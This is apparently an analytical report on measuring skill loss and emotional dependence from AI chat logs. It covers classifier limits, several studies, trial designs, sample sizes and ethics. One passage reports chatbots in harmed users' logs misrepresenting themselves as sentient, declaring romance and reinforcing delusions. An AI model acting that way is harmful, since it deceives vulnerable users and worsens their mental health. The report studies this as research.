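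The classifier would also have to tell apart people who use the same product differently. If it labels every conversation in a tutoring mode "learning" and every conversation in ordinary chat "delegation", its labels add no information about the user beyond the product setting.

Next, the pattern would have to predict unaided performance in people who weren't in the original trial, including after a delay and on new kinds of problem. Analysts would need to know how well those people could do the task beforehand, because otherwise the pattern might only identify people who were already struggling. The company would also have to make sure nobody used AI on the test. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second, despite stricter warnings. An unsupervised test emailed to users would have the same problem.

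The trial's participants must also resemble the people in the logs. Trials mostly study learners, but many people who use AI at work already have the skill or don't want to learn it. Suppose 60% of learners who ask for finished answers fail an unaided test, compared with 30% of other learners. A company finds a million users who ask for finished answers and announces that AI has caused 300,000 of them to fail. If only one in eight is trying to learn the skill, the figure should be at most 37,500. It would be that high only if asking for finished answers caused the whole difference in failure rates, and establishing that would require an experiment that changed how people used the AI.

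Finally, the relationship might not last. Shen and Tamkin studied a chat assistant over about an hour, and they expect agents that do more of the work to leave people with even less understanding. A company would have to repeat the tests when its product changed, and it would have to follow people for much longer to learn about skills that take years to build.

Large-scale evidence of this kind is possible where a product has tests built in. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. Fan found no study of comparable scale that links people's use of a general-purpose chatbot to their unaided performance.

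Even a well-tested pattern would be a poor basis for judging one person. In the second fractions experiment, people who got direct answers scored 0.36 standard deviations below the control group. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who got direct answers would score lower than a randomly chosen person in the control group only about 60% of the time.

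## Judging claims of emotional dependence

Transcripts can contain more direct evidence of emotional dependence than of skill loss, because people seldom tell a chatbot that they are losing a skill, but some do say that they can't cope without the chatbot. A user may write that she panicked during an outage, that she no longer wants to talk to anyone else, or that she skipped work to keep chatting. But such messages can also come from people who aren't dependent, and many dependent users never send one.

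### Role-play, figures of speech and silence

Role-play is a common source of confusion on companion apps. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, collected chats from users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. They found romantic role-play in 68.0% of the sessions and requests for emotional or social support in 80.3%. These categories can be misleading because a request for support may itself be role-play. The supplement to the version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026 gives three examples of emotional support. In one, the user wants the strength to "carry on their legacy" and advice on "their role in an ongoing conflict", but is probably speaking as a character in a war story.

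Some classifiers try to exclude fiction. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) instructed their classifier to ignore the story itself when a user wants help writing one. This should prevent a novelist's lonely heroine from being mistaken for a lonely user, but the instruction doesn't mention role-play, in which the user speaks as the character.

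Figures of speech and ordinary frustration can cause similar errors. "I'd be lost without you" may be a joke about help with a spreadsheet. One of Phang and colleagues' classifiers is meant to detect distress when the chatbot is unavailable, but its criteria include frustration when the chatbot is slow or fails to serve the user's purpose. A programmer who swears at a slow reply could meet them.

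Users' omissions are also hard to interpret. Someone who never mentions her friends may have plenty of them and no reason to discuss them with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes concerning reliance as exclusive attachment "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations". A transcript contains evidence of these effects only if the user mentions them. Another person might chat about Roman history every night because she can't sleep otherwise, but unless she says so, her log would show only late-night conversations about Rome.

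### OpenAI and MIT's study of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab made the most thorough attempt so far to compare logs with other evidence. They combined automated labels, a survey and a randomised trial.

"Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT" uses 25 automated classifiers. Five covered the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. The other 20 detected narrower cues, such as affectionate language or a preference for the chatbot over people. To save computing time, the software ran a narrow classifier only if a related broad one had returned a positive result. The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples.

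The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. Each day, they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of heavy users and kept them in it for the rest of the study. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users. Software labelled more than three million conversations without anyone reading them.

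Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. On most classifiers, the typical person triggered a flag in fewer than 1% of conversations. Only the top tenth of users triggered flags regularly, and a few people did so in more than half their conversations.

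MIT Media Lab warns that averages across a platform may hide effects on a small group of users. For example, if 1% of users go from having 10% of their conversations flagged to 60%, and nobody else changes, the average rate across users rises by only half a percentage point.

The researchers also followed the heavy users over three months and fitted a straight line to the daily share of flagged conversations for each person with at least 14 days of activity. Most people's lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group's sloped upwards. This is weak evidence that emotional use tends to fade, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If that day was also unusually emotional, their later conversations would tend to be less emotional anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model or something in users' lives caused the increases in the small group.

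#### The survey

In November 2024, 4,076 people answered a short survey, 1,743 of them heavy users. Heavy users and other respondents gave broadly similar answers, but heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. The survey may have missed people who mainly talked to ChatGPT on a phone, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones.

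Among about 400 people with both survey answers and labelled conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection in their chats, sought more support and more often attributed human qualities to it. This suggests that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves. But a person can consider ChatGPT a friend without depending on it, and may be happy to go a weekend without it.

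#### The randomised trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and answered questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

The researchers randomly assigned two things:

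- **How people talked to ChatGPT:** by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive, "engaging" voice.
- **What they talked about:** personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

In a month-long study, all participants used ChatGPT, and the time they spent on it was not randomly assigned. On average, they ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. Without a comparison group that had no chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change or whether something else did, such as the holidays or the time of year.

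The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. The revised abstract instead reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

Comparing people who spent equal time was a problem because the assigned mode affected how long they talked, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day for text to 6.16 for the engaging voice. Six minutes a day was typical for the engaging voice but high for text, so text users who spent that long were keener than most in their group. If keen users also tend to be lonelier, voice would look better in this comparison even if it helped nobody.

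The finding that remained after the revision is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. In the March version, they were lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. Heavy use might have caused this correlation, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could also have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people.

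The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Heavy use in the trial was also modest compared with heavy use in the platform study. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user spent less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

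#### Where labels and self-reports disagreed

Phang and colleagues ran the same classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations, which allowed further comparisons with what people reported:

| People compared | Emotional cues in their chats | Match with self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Considered ChatGPT a friend | More | Good |
| Lonelier or less social before the trial | More | Good |
| Used ChatGPT longest in the trial | More | Good: they also reported more dependence |
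| Heavy users on the platform | Up to twice as many or more | Partial: survey answers differed only slightly |
| More dependent early in the trial | No similar pattern | Poor |

The last row matters most for measuring dependence from transcripts. People who reported more emotional dependence after the first week did not show the clear rise in emotional cues that lonelier people did. One possible reason is that few participants were very dependent, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The classifiers might do better among people with severe dependence, but the trial can't show that they do.

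The trial also showed why logs alone can't establish that talking aloud makes people more emotional. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. But when the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that voice users' conversations contained more emotional cues. Phang and colleagues think that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

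If a company makes its chatbot more affectionate, a combined score for "emotional use" could also rise without any user becoming more attached. Eight of the 20 narrow classifiers look for cues in the chatbot's messages or in exchanges between the chatbot and the user, such as the chatbot using a pet name. In the trial, the engaging voice produced more of these cues than the neutral voice, but users did not consistently respond with more of their own.

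Long conversations create the same problem as in Karnam and colleagues' count of steered conversations, because one flagged message in the trial was enough to flag a whole conversation. Phang and colleagues tested a correction, which calculates the chance that a random selection of *K* messages would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation of *N* messages, *m* of them flagged, the score is

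1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*)/C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. With *K* = 10, a 50-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.2 instead of 1. The heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's after this correction, but the overall pattern remained.

### OpenAI's two rates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The first figure amounts to 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

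The share of users flagged as attached is higher than the share of messages flagged because a few messages are enough to flag a person, while all her other messages still count in the total. Suppose a million people send 50 messages each in a week. Then 0.15% of users is 1,500 people, and 0.03% of messages is 15,000. If all the flagged messages came from the flagged people, they sent an average of ten each. Ten messages would be 20% of a flagged person's total if she sent 50 that week, but only 2% if she sent 500.

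One rate can also change without the other. If everyone else in this example started using ChatGPT for coding and doubled their messages, the message rate would fall by almost half, to about 0.015%, even though the number of attached people stayed the same.

A weekly user rate also doesn't determine the yearly rate. If the same people were active every week for a year and 0.15% of them were flagged each week, the share flagged at least once could range from 0.15%, if the same people were flagged every time, to 7.8%, if no one was flagged twice.

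Neither rate estimates how many people are dependent. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable with these. The message rate is close to the 1 in 2,500 conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as severe "reliance and dependency" on Claude, but the two companies used different definitions, and a conversation contains many messages.

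In the same announcement, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses about emotional reliance by around 80%. That figure describes how the model responds to attached users, so it doesn't show that any of them became less attached.

Another OpenAI post, on recognising context in sensitive conversations, says that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. It covers self-harm and harm to others rather than emotional reliance.

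### Chat histories paired with surveys

Smaller studies can ask people about their lives and then read their chats. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who used Character.AI, and 237 of them donated a total of 464,687 messages. The share of people who used the chatbots for companionship depended greatly on how the researchers measured it:

| Measure | Share using chatbots for companionship |
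|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main use | 11.8% |
| Described the chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% |
| Had at least one companionship conversation (donors only) | 92.9% |

The first measure will miss people who came for entertainment and became attached, while the last will include people who acted out a single romance. The survey also recorded how many close friends and relatives people had, which chats rarely reveal. Those with fewer were more likely to name companionship as their main use. Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship when they measured companionship from the chats, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

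People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if their use was intensive or they disclosed a lot about themselves. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, which seems to contradict the ChatGPT trial. Part of the explanation may be that "intensity" meant something different. Only one of the seven questions in Zhang and colleagues' scale asked about time spent chatting. Another asked whether people were proud to tell others about their chatbot use, and happier people may be prouder. A third asked whether they felt "out of touch" after a while without chatting, which is close to a question about dependence.

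The donated chats also came from an unusual group, who disclosed more to chatbots and had lower well-being than people who kept their chats private. The researchers statistically corrected for who donated, but they based the correction on age, gender, relationship status and length of use, not on disclosure or well-being. The supplement's table associates donation with less intensive use, but the accompanying text associates it with more.

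*Living with AI Companions* followed up the Character.AI users a year later. Those who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, but those who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to be. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The researchers conclude that less time with people mainly explains the lower well-being, but their estimates give this only limited support. For intensity of use, time with people accounted for −0.02 standard deviations of the association with well-being. The remainder was larger, at −0.06, but not statistically significant. These answers also came from the same survey, so unhappiness could have led people both to withdraw from others and to chat more.

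In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied people aged 18 to 25 who used ChatGPT for ordinary purposes. They measured "attachment anxiety", a tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance, in 168 people and analysed 19,930 messages from the 105 who had usable chat histories. More anxious people said they got more emotional relief and understanding from ChatGPT. They also used more emotional words, referred to themselves more often and wrote more about the future.

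These clues probably reflect the person more than ChatGPT's effect on her. The questionnaire was about romantic partners, and an anxious person may write anxiously to everyone. An analyst reading the log could mistake a lifelong trait for growing dependence on the chatbot.

Wang and colleagues also describe anxious users as more dependent, but they measured dependency with only one question, which was whether people worried about relying too heavily on ChatGPT "for tasks". Someone could worry about that without feeling any attachment. The language analysis used only messages of fewer than 20 words, to exclude pasted homework and code. This was sensible, but it would also have excluded most long accounts of a breakup or a panic attack.

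### Nineteen people who reported harm

Studies of typical users contain few severe cases, so researchers sometimes start with people who have come to harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories about chatbots reinforcing delusions.

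Researchers labelled messages with 28 codes. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

Logs like these, which average more than 20,000 messages per person, can show how a harmful exchange develops, including who first mentions love, what the chatbot replies and whether its safeguards weaken as the conversation continues. They can also suggest which behaviours a company should test for. They are less informative about cause, because romantic messages and claims of sentience might keep people talking or might result from their talking so much, as Moore and colleagues say.

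A low rate of concerning messages is weak evidence that few users are harmed. In the same logs, Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, about 0.02% of all the messages, even though everyone in the group had reported harm.

The 19 cases cannot show how common such harm is, because the researchers chose people who had already experienced it. They also cannot show how dangerous a particular pattern is. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million heavy users come to harm, and that the chatbot claimed to be sentient in 90% of those cases. If it made the same claim to 10% of the unharmed users, 100,800 people would have heard it. Of those, 900 would have come to harm, or about 0.9%, compared with about 0.01% of the people who never heard it. The claim would be a serious warning sign, even though most people who heard it would be unharmed. A study of harmed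 users alone could estimate how many of them heard the claim, but not how many unharmed users heard it or how many heavy users there are in total.

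## Designing a follow-up study

To settle a claim about dependence, researchers have to measure something outside the transcripts. They also need to compare people whose AI use differs for a reason unrelated to their skills or their troubles. What they should measure depends on the claim:

| Claim | Measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Users overrely on the AI | How often they accept errors that researchers planted, or that experts found later by checking a sample | How often they accept correct outputs |
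| Users are losing a skill | Repeated tests without AI | Similar people who use it less or not at all |
| Users delegate sensibly | Both kinds of test, plus the results of the work | The same kind of work with less delegation |
| Users are emotionally dependent | Validated questionnaires, plus sleep, attendance at work and time with other people | The same people earlier, and similar people with less access |

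A follow-up study that measures only one work outcome can mislead. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer service workers an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested replies. Workers with access finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but their customers were about as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Among workers who had the best ratings beforehand, ratings fell and more customers came back. Average speed and ratings alone would not have shown the unchanged return rate or the decline among these workers.

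The questionnaire also has to measure the kind of dependence the study makes claims about. LLM-D12 has separate questions on "instrumental" dependency, which concerns tasks, and "relational" dependency. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used only the instrumental questions because it was a study of work. A study of emotional dependence would need the relational ones.

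### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

#### A panel that links logs to tests

In a linked panel, users let researchers combine their logs with test scores and surveys. A company might test 5,000 people's unaided writing every six months, then compare those who began delegating more writing to AI with those who didn't. Anthropic's survey of 9,700 users linked answers to usage but included no tests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* compared practice records with results from contests that ban AI.

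A follow-up study could also use official records to measure outcomes. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to administrative records and ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings and recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. This is useful evidence about the labour market, but it does not show whether workers kept their skills, since a worker can lose a skill without losing pay.

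The panel design assumes that people who began delegating more would otherwise have developed like everyone else. This assumption fails if, for example, people delegate more because they are already struggling. Frequent tests help because if a score began falling before delegation rose, delegation is unlikely to have caused the fall.

#### Outages, staggered launches and new defaults

Outside events sometimes change people's access to AI. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using more than 8,000 accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Among those in Italy who listed an organisation on their profile, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about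 half, from roughly 2.4%, in the first two working days of the block, and then recovered.

This looks like dependence, but Kreitmeir and Raschky think people were probably busy getting around the ban, because use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose. Their other measures of output did not change significantly. A later analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no systematic overall effect on output. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal both when access was lost and when it returned. This is a stronger test because an effect of the ban should reverse when the ban ends, but people could still have switched to other models.

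When a launch reaches people at different times, researchers can compare earlier and later users over a longer period. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after students adopted AI. The estimates assume that early and late adopters' scores would have changed similarly without AI, which is doubtful if students turned to AI when schoolwork became harder.

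A company can avoid that assumption by giving teams the tool in random order. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes this for a tool that checks people's work. Researchers would measure everyone's expertise before the rollout and later test people without the tool. Because more teams would have the tool each month, the analysis would need to adjust for the date. The comparison would end when the last team gets the tool, because no team would be left without it.

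A launch that isn't staggered allows only a before-and-after comparison, as in the Polish colonoscopy study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that those doctors lost skill: neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. A default that changes for only some customers provides a comparison group, but the few weeks available with Claude Code's auto mode were too short to detect most skill loss.

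#### Randomized encouragement

A company can encourage a random half of its users to use AI differently, for instance by reminding them each week to write a draft before asking for one. Suppose 20% of the reminded users start doing so, and average unaided writing scores are 0.02 standard deviations higher in the reminded half. The effect among people who changed is then 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations.

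This calculation assumes that the reminder affects scores only by changing AI use, and that it doesn't make anyone write fewer drafts. A reminder containing writing tips would break the first assumption, because people could learn from the tips. The result applies only to people who respond to reminders, which may exclude those who delegate the most.

Changing the price of help, as in the logic-puzzle experiment, is a stronger form of encouragement. Researchers should check the usage logs to see whether it changed how much participants used the AI, because in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, some participants' reports of their AI use disagreed with the logs.

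#### Randomized features

A company could change the product for a random half of users. Trattner proposes comparing two versions of a fact-checking assistant. One gives its verdict immediately, while the other presents evidence and asks for the user's judgment first. Any difference in users' later skill would reflect the combined effect of everything that differs between the versions, including the extra effort and the order of information.

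Comparing two versions can't show whether either is worse than having no AI. Trattner therefore adds a group that practises without AI and one that does something unrelated. In his invented example, people later judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The AI group has learned as much as it would have by practising without AI, even if its members do much worse on the day they lose the tool.

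#### Randomized access or withdrawal

Randomly assigning access to AI gives the strongest evidence about whether it changes unaided skill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the "skilling effect" as the difference between how well people decide alone after repeated AI help and how well they would have decided had they never received it, so a negative value means skill loss.

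The supervised trial of 211 students described earlier shows how logs can contribute to a follow-up study. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) collected ChatGPT logs from the students who were allowed to use AI while studying a topic and writing an essay. On an unaided test the same day, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without access.

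Only about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. If access made no difference to the rest, the same-day gain among users was about 10 points (7.2 ÷ 0.7). Contractor and Reyes also used the logs to identify students who had AI write for them instead of using it as a tutor, but these were only 9% of AI users, or about seven if half of the 211 students had access.

The design assumes that people follow their assignment and that the groups don't affect each other. It fails if people refuse to take part, if those without access borrow a colleague's account, or if those with access ignore the tool. In the Alibaba trial, 17.9% of the workers with access never used it.

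### Separating disruption from lost skill

Poor work on the first day without AI may only reflect a disrupted routine. Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days. One junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Participants underestimated how long tasks would take, found ordinary web searches tiring and postponed work until they could use AI again.

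Oh and colleagues interpret these problems as signs that people had arranged their work around AI, rather than as a loss of skill. But all the participants said that AI had hindered their skill development. The study had no skill tests or comparison group, so it can't settle the disagreement.

Three tests and a comparison group would help. Suppose an employer tests its customer service staff before any of them has a chatbot, gives it to a random half for six months, then takes it away. The invented scores below show two possible outcomes for the chatbot group:

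| | Before the chatbot | First day without it | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the chatbot | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Had it, routines disrupted | 70% | 60% | 72% |
| Had it, skill lost | 70% | 60% | 64% |

A test on the first day alone couldn't distinguish the last two rows. The later test also leaves some doubt, because two weeks of writing replies by hand might restore a lost skill. The employer could therefore give a random half of the chatbot group a short session just before the first test that explains where to find templates and refund policies but includes no writing practice. If their scores were close to 72%, the problem was probably the routine rather than lost skill.

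Immediate tests can also be too reassuring. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions without AI just after finishing a task. Some of the gains from having AI carried over, and there was no sign of harm. But the questions were about that same task, and the researchers say the results don't measure durable skill.

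### How many people to test

The number of people required in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An effect of 0.1 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

| Difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
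|---|---|
| 0.45 standard deviations | About 78 |
| 0.20 | About 390 |
| 0.10 | About 1,570 |
| 0.02 | About 39,000 |

The last row applies when encouragement changes the behaviour of only 20% of people and the effect among them is 0.1. The difference between the groups is then 0.02 instead of 0.1, so the study needs 25 times as many people. Few researchers could test 78,000 people, which is a good reason to find an encouragement that works on more people or to randomize access instead.

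The first two rows are the effect sizes for unaided fraction solving that Liu, Christian and colleagues found before and after they fixed the exclusion problem. Anyone who planned a study around the first effect would recruit 78 people per group and have only about a 24% chance of detecting the second.

A baseline test reduces the number of participants required. If baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them cuts the 1,570 to about 800 (1,570 × (1 − 0.7²)). If 20% of participants drop out before the final test, researchers need to recruit 25% more than the target. Randomizing teams rather than individuals also increases the number required, because people in the same team tend to have similar scores.

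### When people refuse to work without AI

METR has run into a problem that any withdrawal study may face. In early 2025, it asked experienced open-source programmers to propose tasks, then randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and collected data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks.

This time, more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

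The ten programmers who had been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the 47 new recruits was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger.

A trial's estimate of the time AI saves can change a lot if participants withhold some tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to three hours each, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If she withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will show a saving of only 10%.

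*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence that AI speeds up work more on tasks where programmers expect it to help more. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The reanalysis covers only tasks that people submitted, so the gains on the tasks they withheld could be larger still.

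The absence of programmers who refuse to take part probably makes the speedup look too small, but its effect on a study of skill loss is harder to predict. The study will understate the loss if those programmers have lost the most skill, but it may overstate the loss if they are strong programmers who get more from AI. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she didn't think she could do it without ChatGPT. A four-day study could therefore miss the work for which someone most depends on AI.

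#### Is refusal evidence of dependence?

Refusal to work without AI is good evidence that people rely on it and don't want to give it up, but weak evidence that they have lost a skill. One of METR's programmers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A programmer may refuse to work without AI for that reason and still have the skill to do it.

The refusal may also make financial sense. Suppose a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without it, and a programmer could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, doing the task by hand would earn her an extra $900 but take 18 more hours, in which she could earn $1,800 elsewhere, so she might refuse even if her skills were perfect.

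Researchers could learn more by randomly varying how much they pay people to work without AI. If most people agreed once the payment covered their lost time, their earlier refusals were probably about money. People who still refused might dislike the work, fear failure or be unable to do it, and only a test could tell these reasons apart. A one-hour paid test would be easier to accept than months without AI.

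METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants don't choose. Both would suit a study of skill. It is also considering assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would prevent people from withholding particular tasks but could deter even more people from taking part. As working without AI becomes a greater disadvantage, transcripts offer a cheaper substitute for trials, but in an account of METR's transcript study, Deng calls for checking transcript-based estimates against a randomized trial.

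### Ethics and access to data

Planted errors require some deception, since people who know where an error is will catch it. Participants can still agree beforehand that some outputs over the coming months may contain deliberate mistakes. Missing one should cause no harm. In the customer service case, the employer could plant the false refund promise in a training exercise, or block the reply before it reached a customer. Afterwards, researchers should tell participants what was wrong. Trattner says they should not delay a necessary correction just to avoid influencing the final test.

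People who give up AI for a study can lose time, money and standing at work. Oh and colleagues obtained ethics approval and told participants they could quit at any time, but some still felt that being without AI put them at a disadvantage. An employer that takes part should extend deadlines and must not see individual scores, because staff can't freely refuse to take part if they think a low score will affect their jobs.

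In a study of emotional dependence, abruptly cutting people off from an AI companion could cause the distress the study is meant to measure. It would be safer to exclude people in crisis and randomly select which of the remaining participants are offered support for a gradual, voluntary reduction in use. Researchers could also recruit a panel in advance and send a short survey after any unplanned outage. This would measure distress during a loss of access that the researchers didn't cause.

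#### Linking records privately

Researchers can link logs to test scores without reading most of the chats. Each volunteer receives a random study number. The company labels a few summary measures, such as automation share, with that number, and the testing team does the same with the scores. An independent organisation joins the two files, deletes the study numbers and publishes only results for groups large enough to hide individuals. Researchers should also ask some volunteers to let people read a sample of their transcripts, since otherwise nobody could check the classifier.

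#### Independence

Companies control the logs and the features that a trial might randomize, so their cooperation is often essential. Two of the researchers on the Alibaba study work for the company. Autor's entry in a public trial registry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lists investigators affiliated with Google. Company involvement doesn't make a result wrong, but outside researchers should write the analysis plan, be able to audit the labels and have a contractual right to publish whatever they find.

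#### Preregistration and dropout

Researchers should publish their main outcome, comparison and sample size before seeing any results. Trattner points out that comparing two versions of an assistant with two control groups produces four comparisons. If these were independent and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

Researchers also need to state in the plan which effects would be too small to matter. A statistically insignificant result may only mean that the study was too small. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers have to show that the range of plausible effects excludes any large enough to matter.

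Participants are free to quit, and some are likely to, especially those who lose access to AI. Uneven dropout can bias the comparison, as uneven exclusions did in the first fractions experiment. Researchers should offer the final test to everyone they randomized, including people who quit or ignored their assignment, and analyse them in their original groups. If many results are still missing, researchers can use the bounds described earlier for users who leave to show how much the conclusion depends on the missing participants.

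### A protocol for junior programmers

The claim that heavy delegation is eroding junior programmers' debugging skill, for example, implies both that their skill is falling and that delegation is the cause. A testable version is that letting an AI agent fix most of their bugs for six months lowers their unaided debugging score by at least 0.2 standard deviations, compared with fixing the bugs themselves.

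1. **Recruitment.** The researchers recruit 1,400 programmers in their first two years of work, no more than one from each team. According to the logs, the agent fixed at least half of each person's bugs in the previous month.
2. **Baseline test.** Everyone spends 90 supervised minutes repairing an unfamiliar program without AI. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), junior engineers worked on a web application with three known bugs, and senior engineers reviewed their anonymized work. Three bugs are too few to score one person precisely, so this test has eight. Participants earn money for each correct repair, which makes low effort a less likely explanation for a low score.
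3. **Random assignment.** Half keep the agent as it is. For the others, it still writes new code but doesn't diagnose or fix bugs, except in emergencies. This should put off fewer people than losing the agent altogether, and it doesn't add any teaching that could raise scores by itself.
4. **Checks during the six months.** The logs record who fixed each bug. Participants also report their use of other AI tools, and employers supply the number of repaired bugs that returned within 30 days.
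5. **Final tests.** Everyone takes an unaided test on the first morning after the six months, followed by a short session on the test software. They take the main test two weeks later, keeping their assigned version of the agent in between. If a gap appears only on the first morning, disruption is the likely cause.
6. **Scoring.** Different people receive the test programs in different orders, so a harder program can't create a trend. Senior engineers score the repairs without knowing the person's group or the test date.

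The sample size allows for imperfect compliance. Suppose the setting changes who does the debugging for only 60% of people, because the rest turn to another AI. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations among that 60% would produce a gap of 0.12 standard deviations between the groups. Detecting it would take about 1,090 people per group, or 560 if baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores. Allowing for 20% dropout raises the 560 to 700.

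The researchers publish the following interpretations before the trial begins:

| Gap on the main test | Heavy delegators' change since baseline | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy delegators score significantly lower | Their scores fell | Delegation is eroding the skill |
| Heavy delegators score significantly lower | Their scores held steady or rose | Delegation is holding the skill back, not eroding it |
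| The 95% interval excludes a deficit of 0.12 or more | Any | The claim is false at the stated size |
| The 95% interval includes both zero and a deficit of 0.12 | Any | The trial has not settled the claim |

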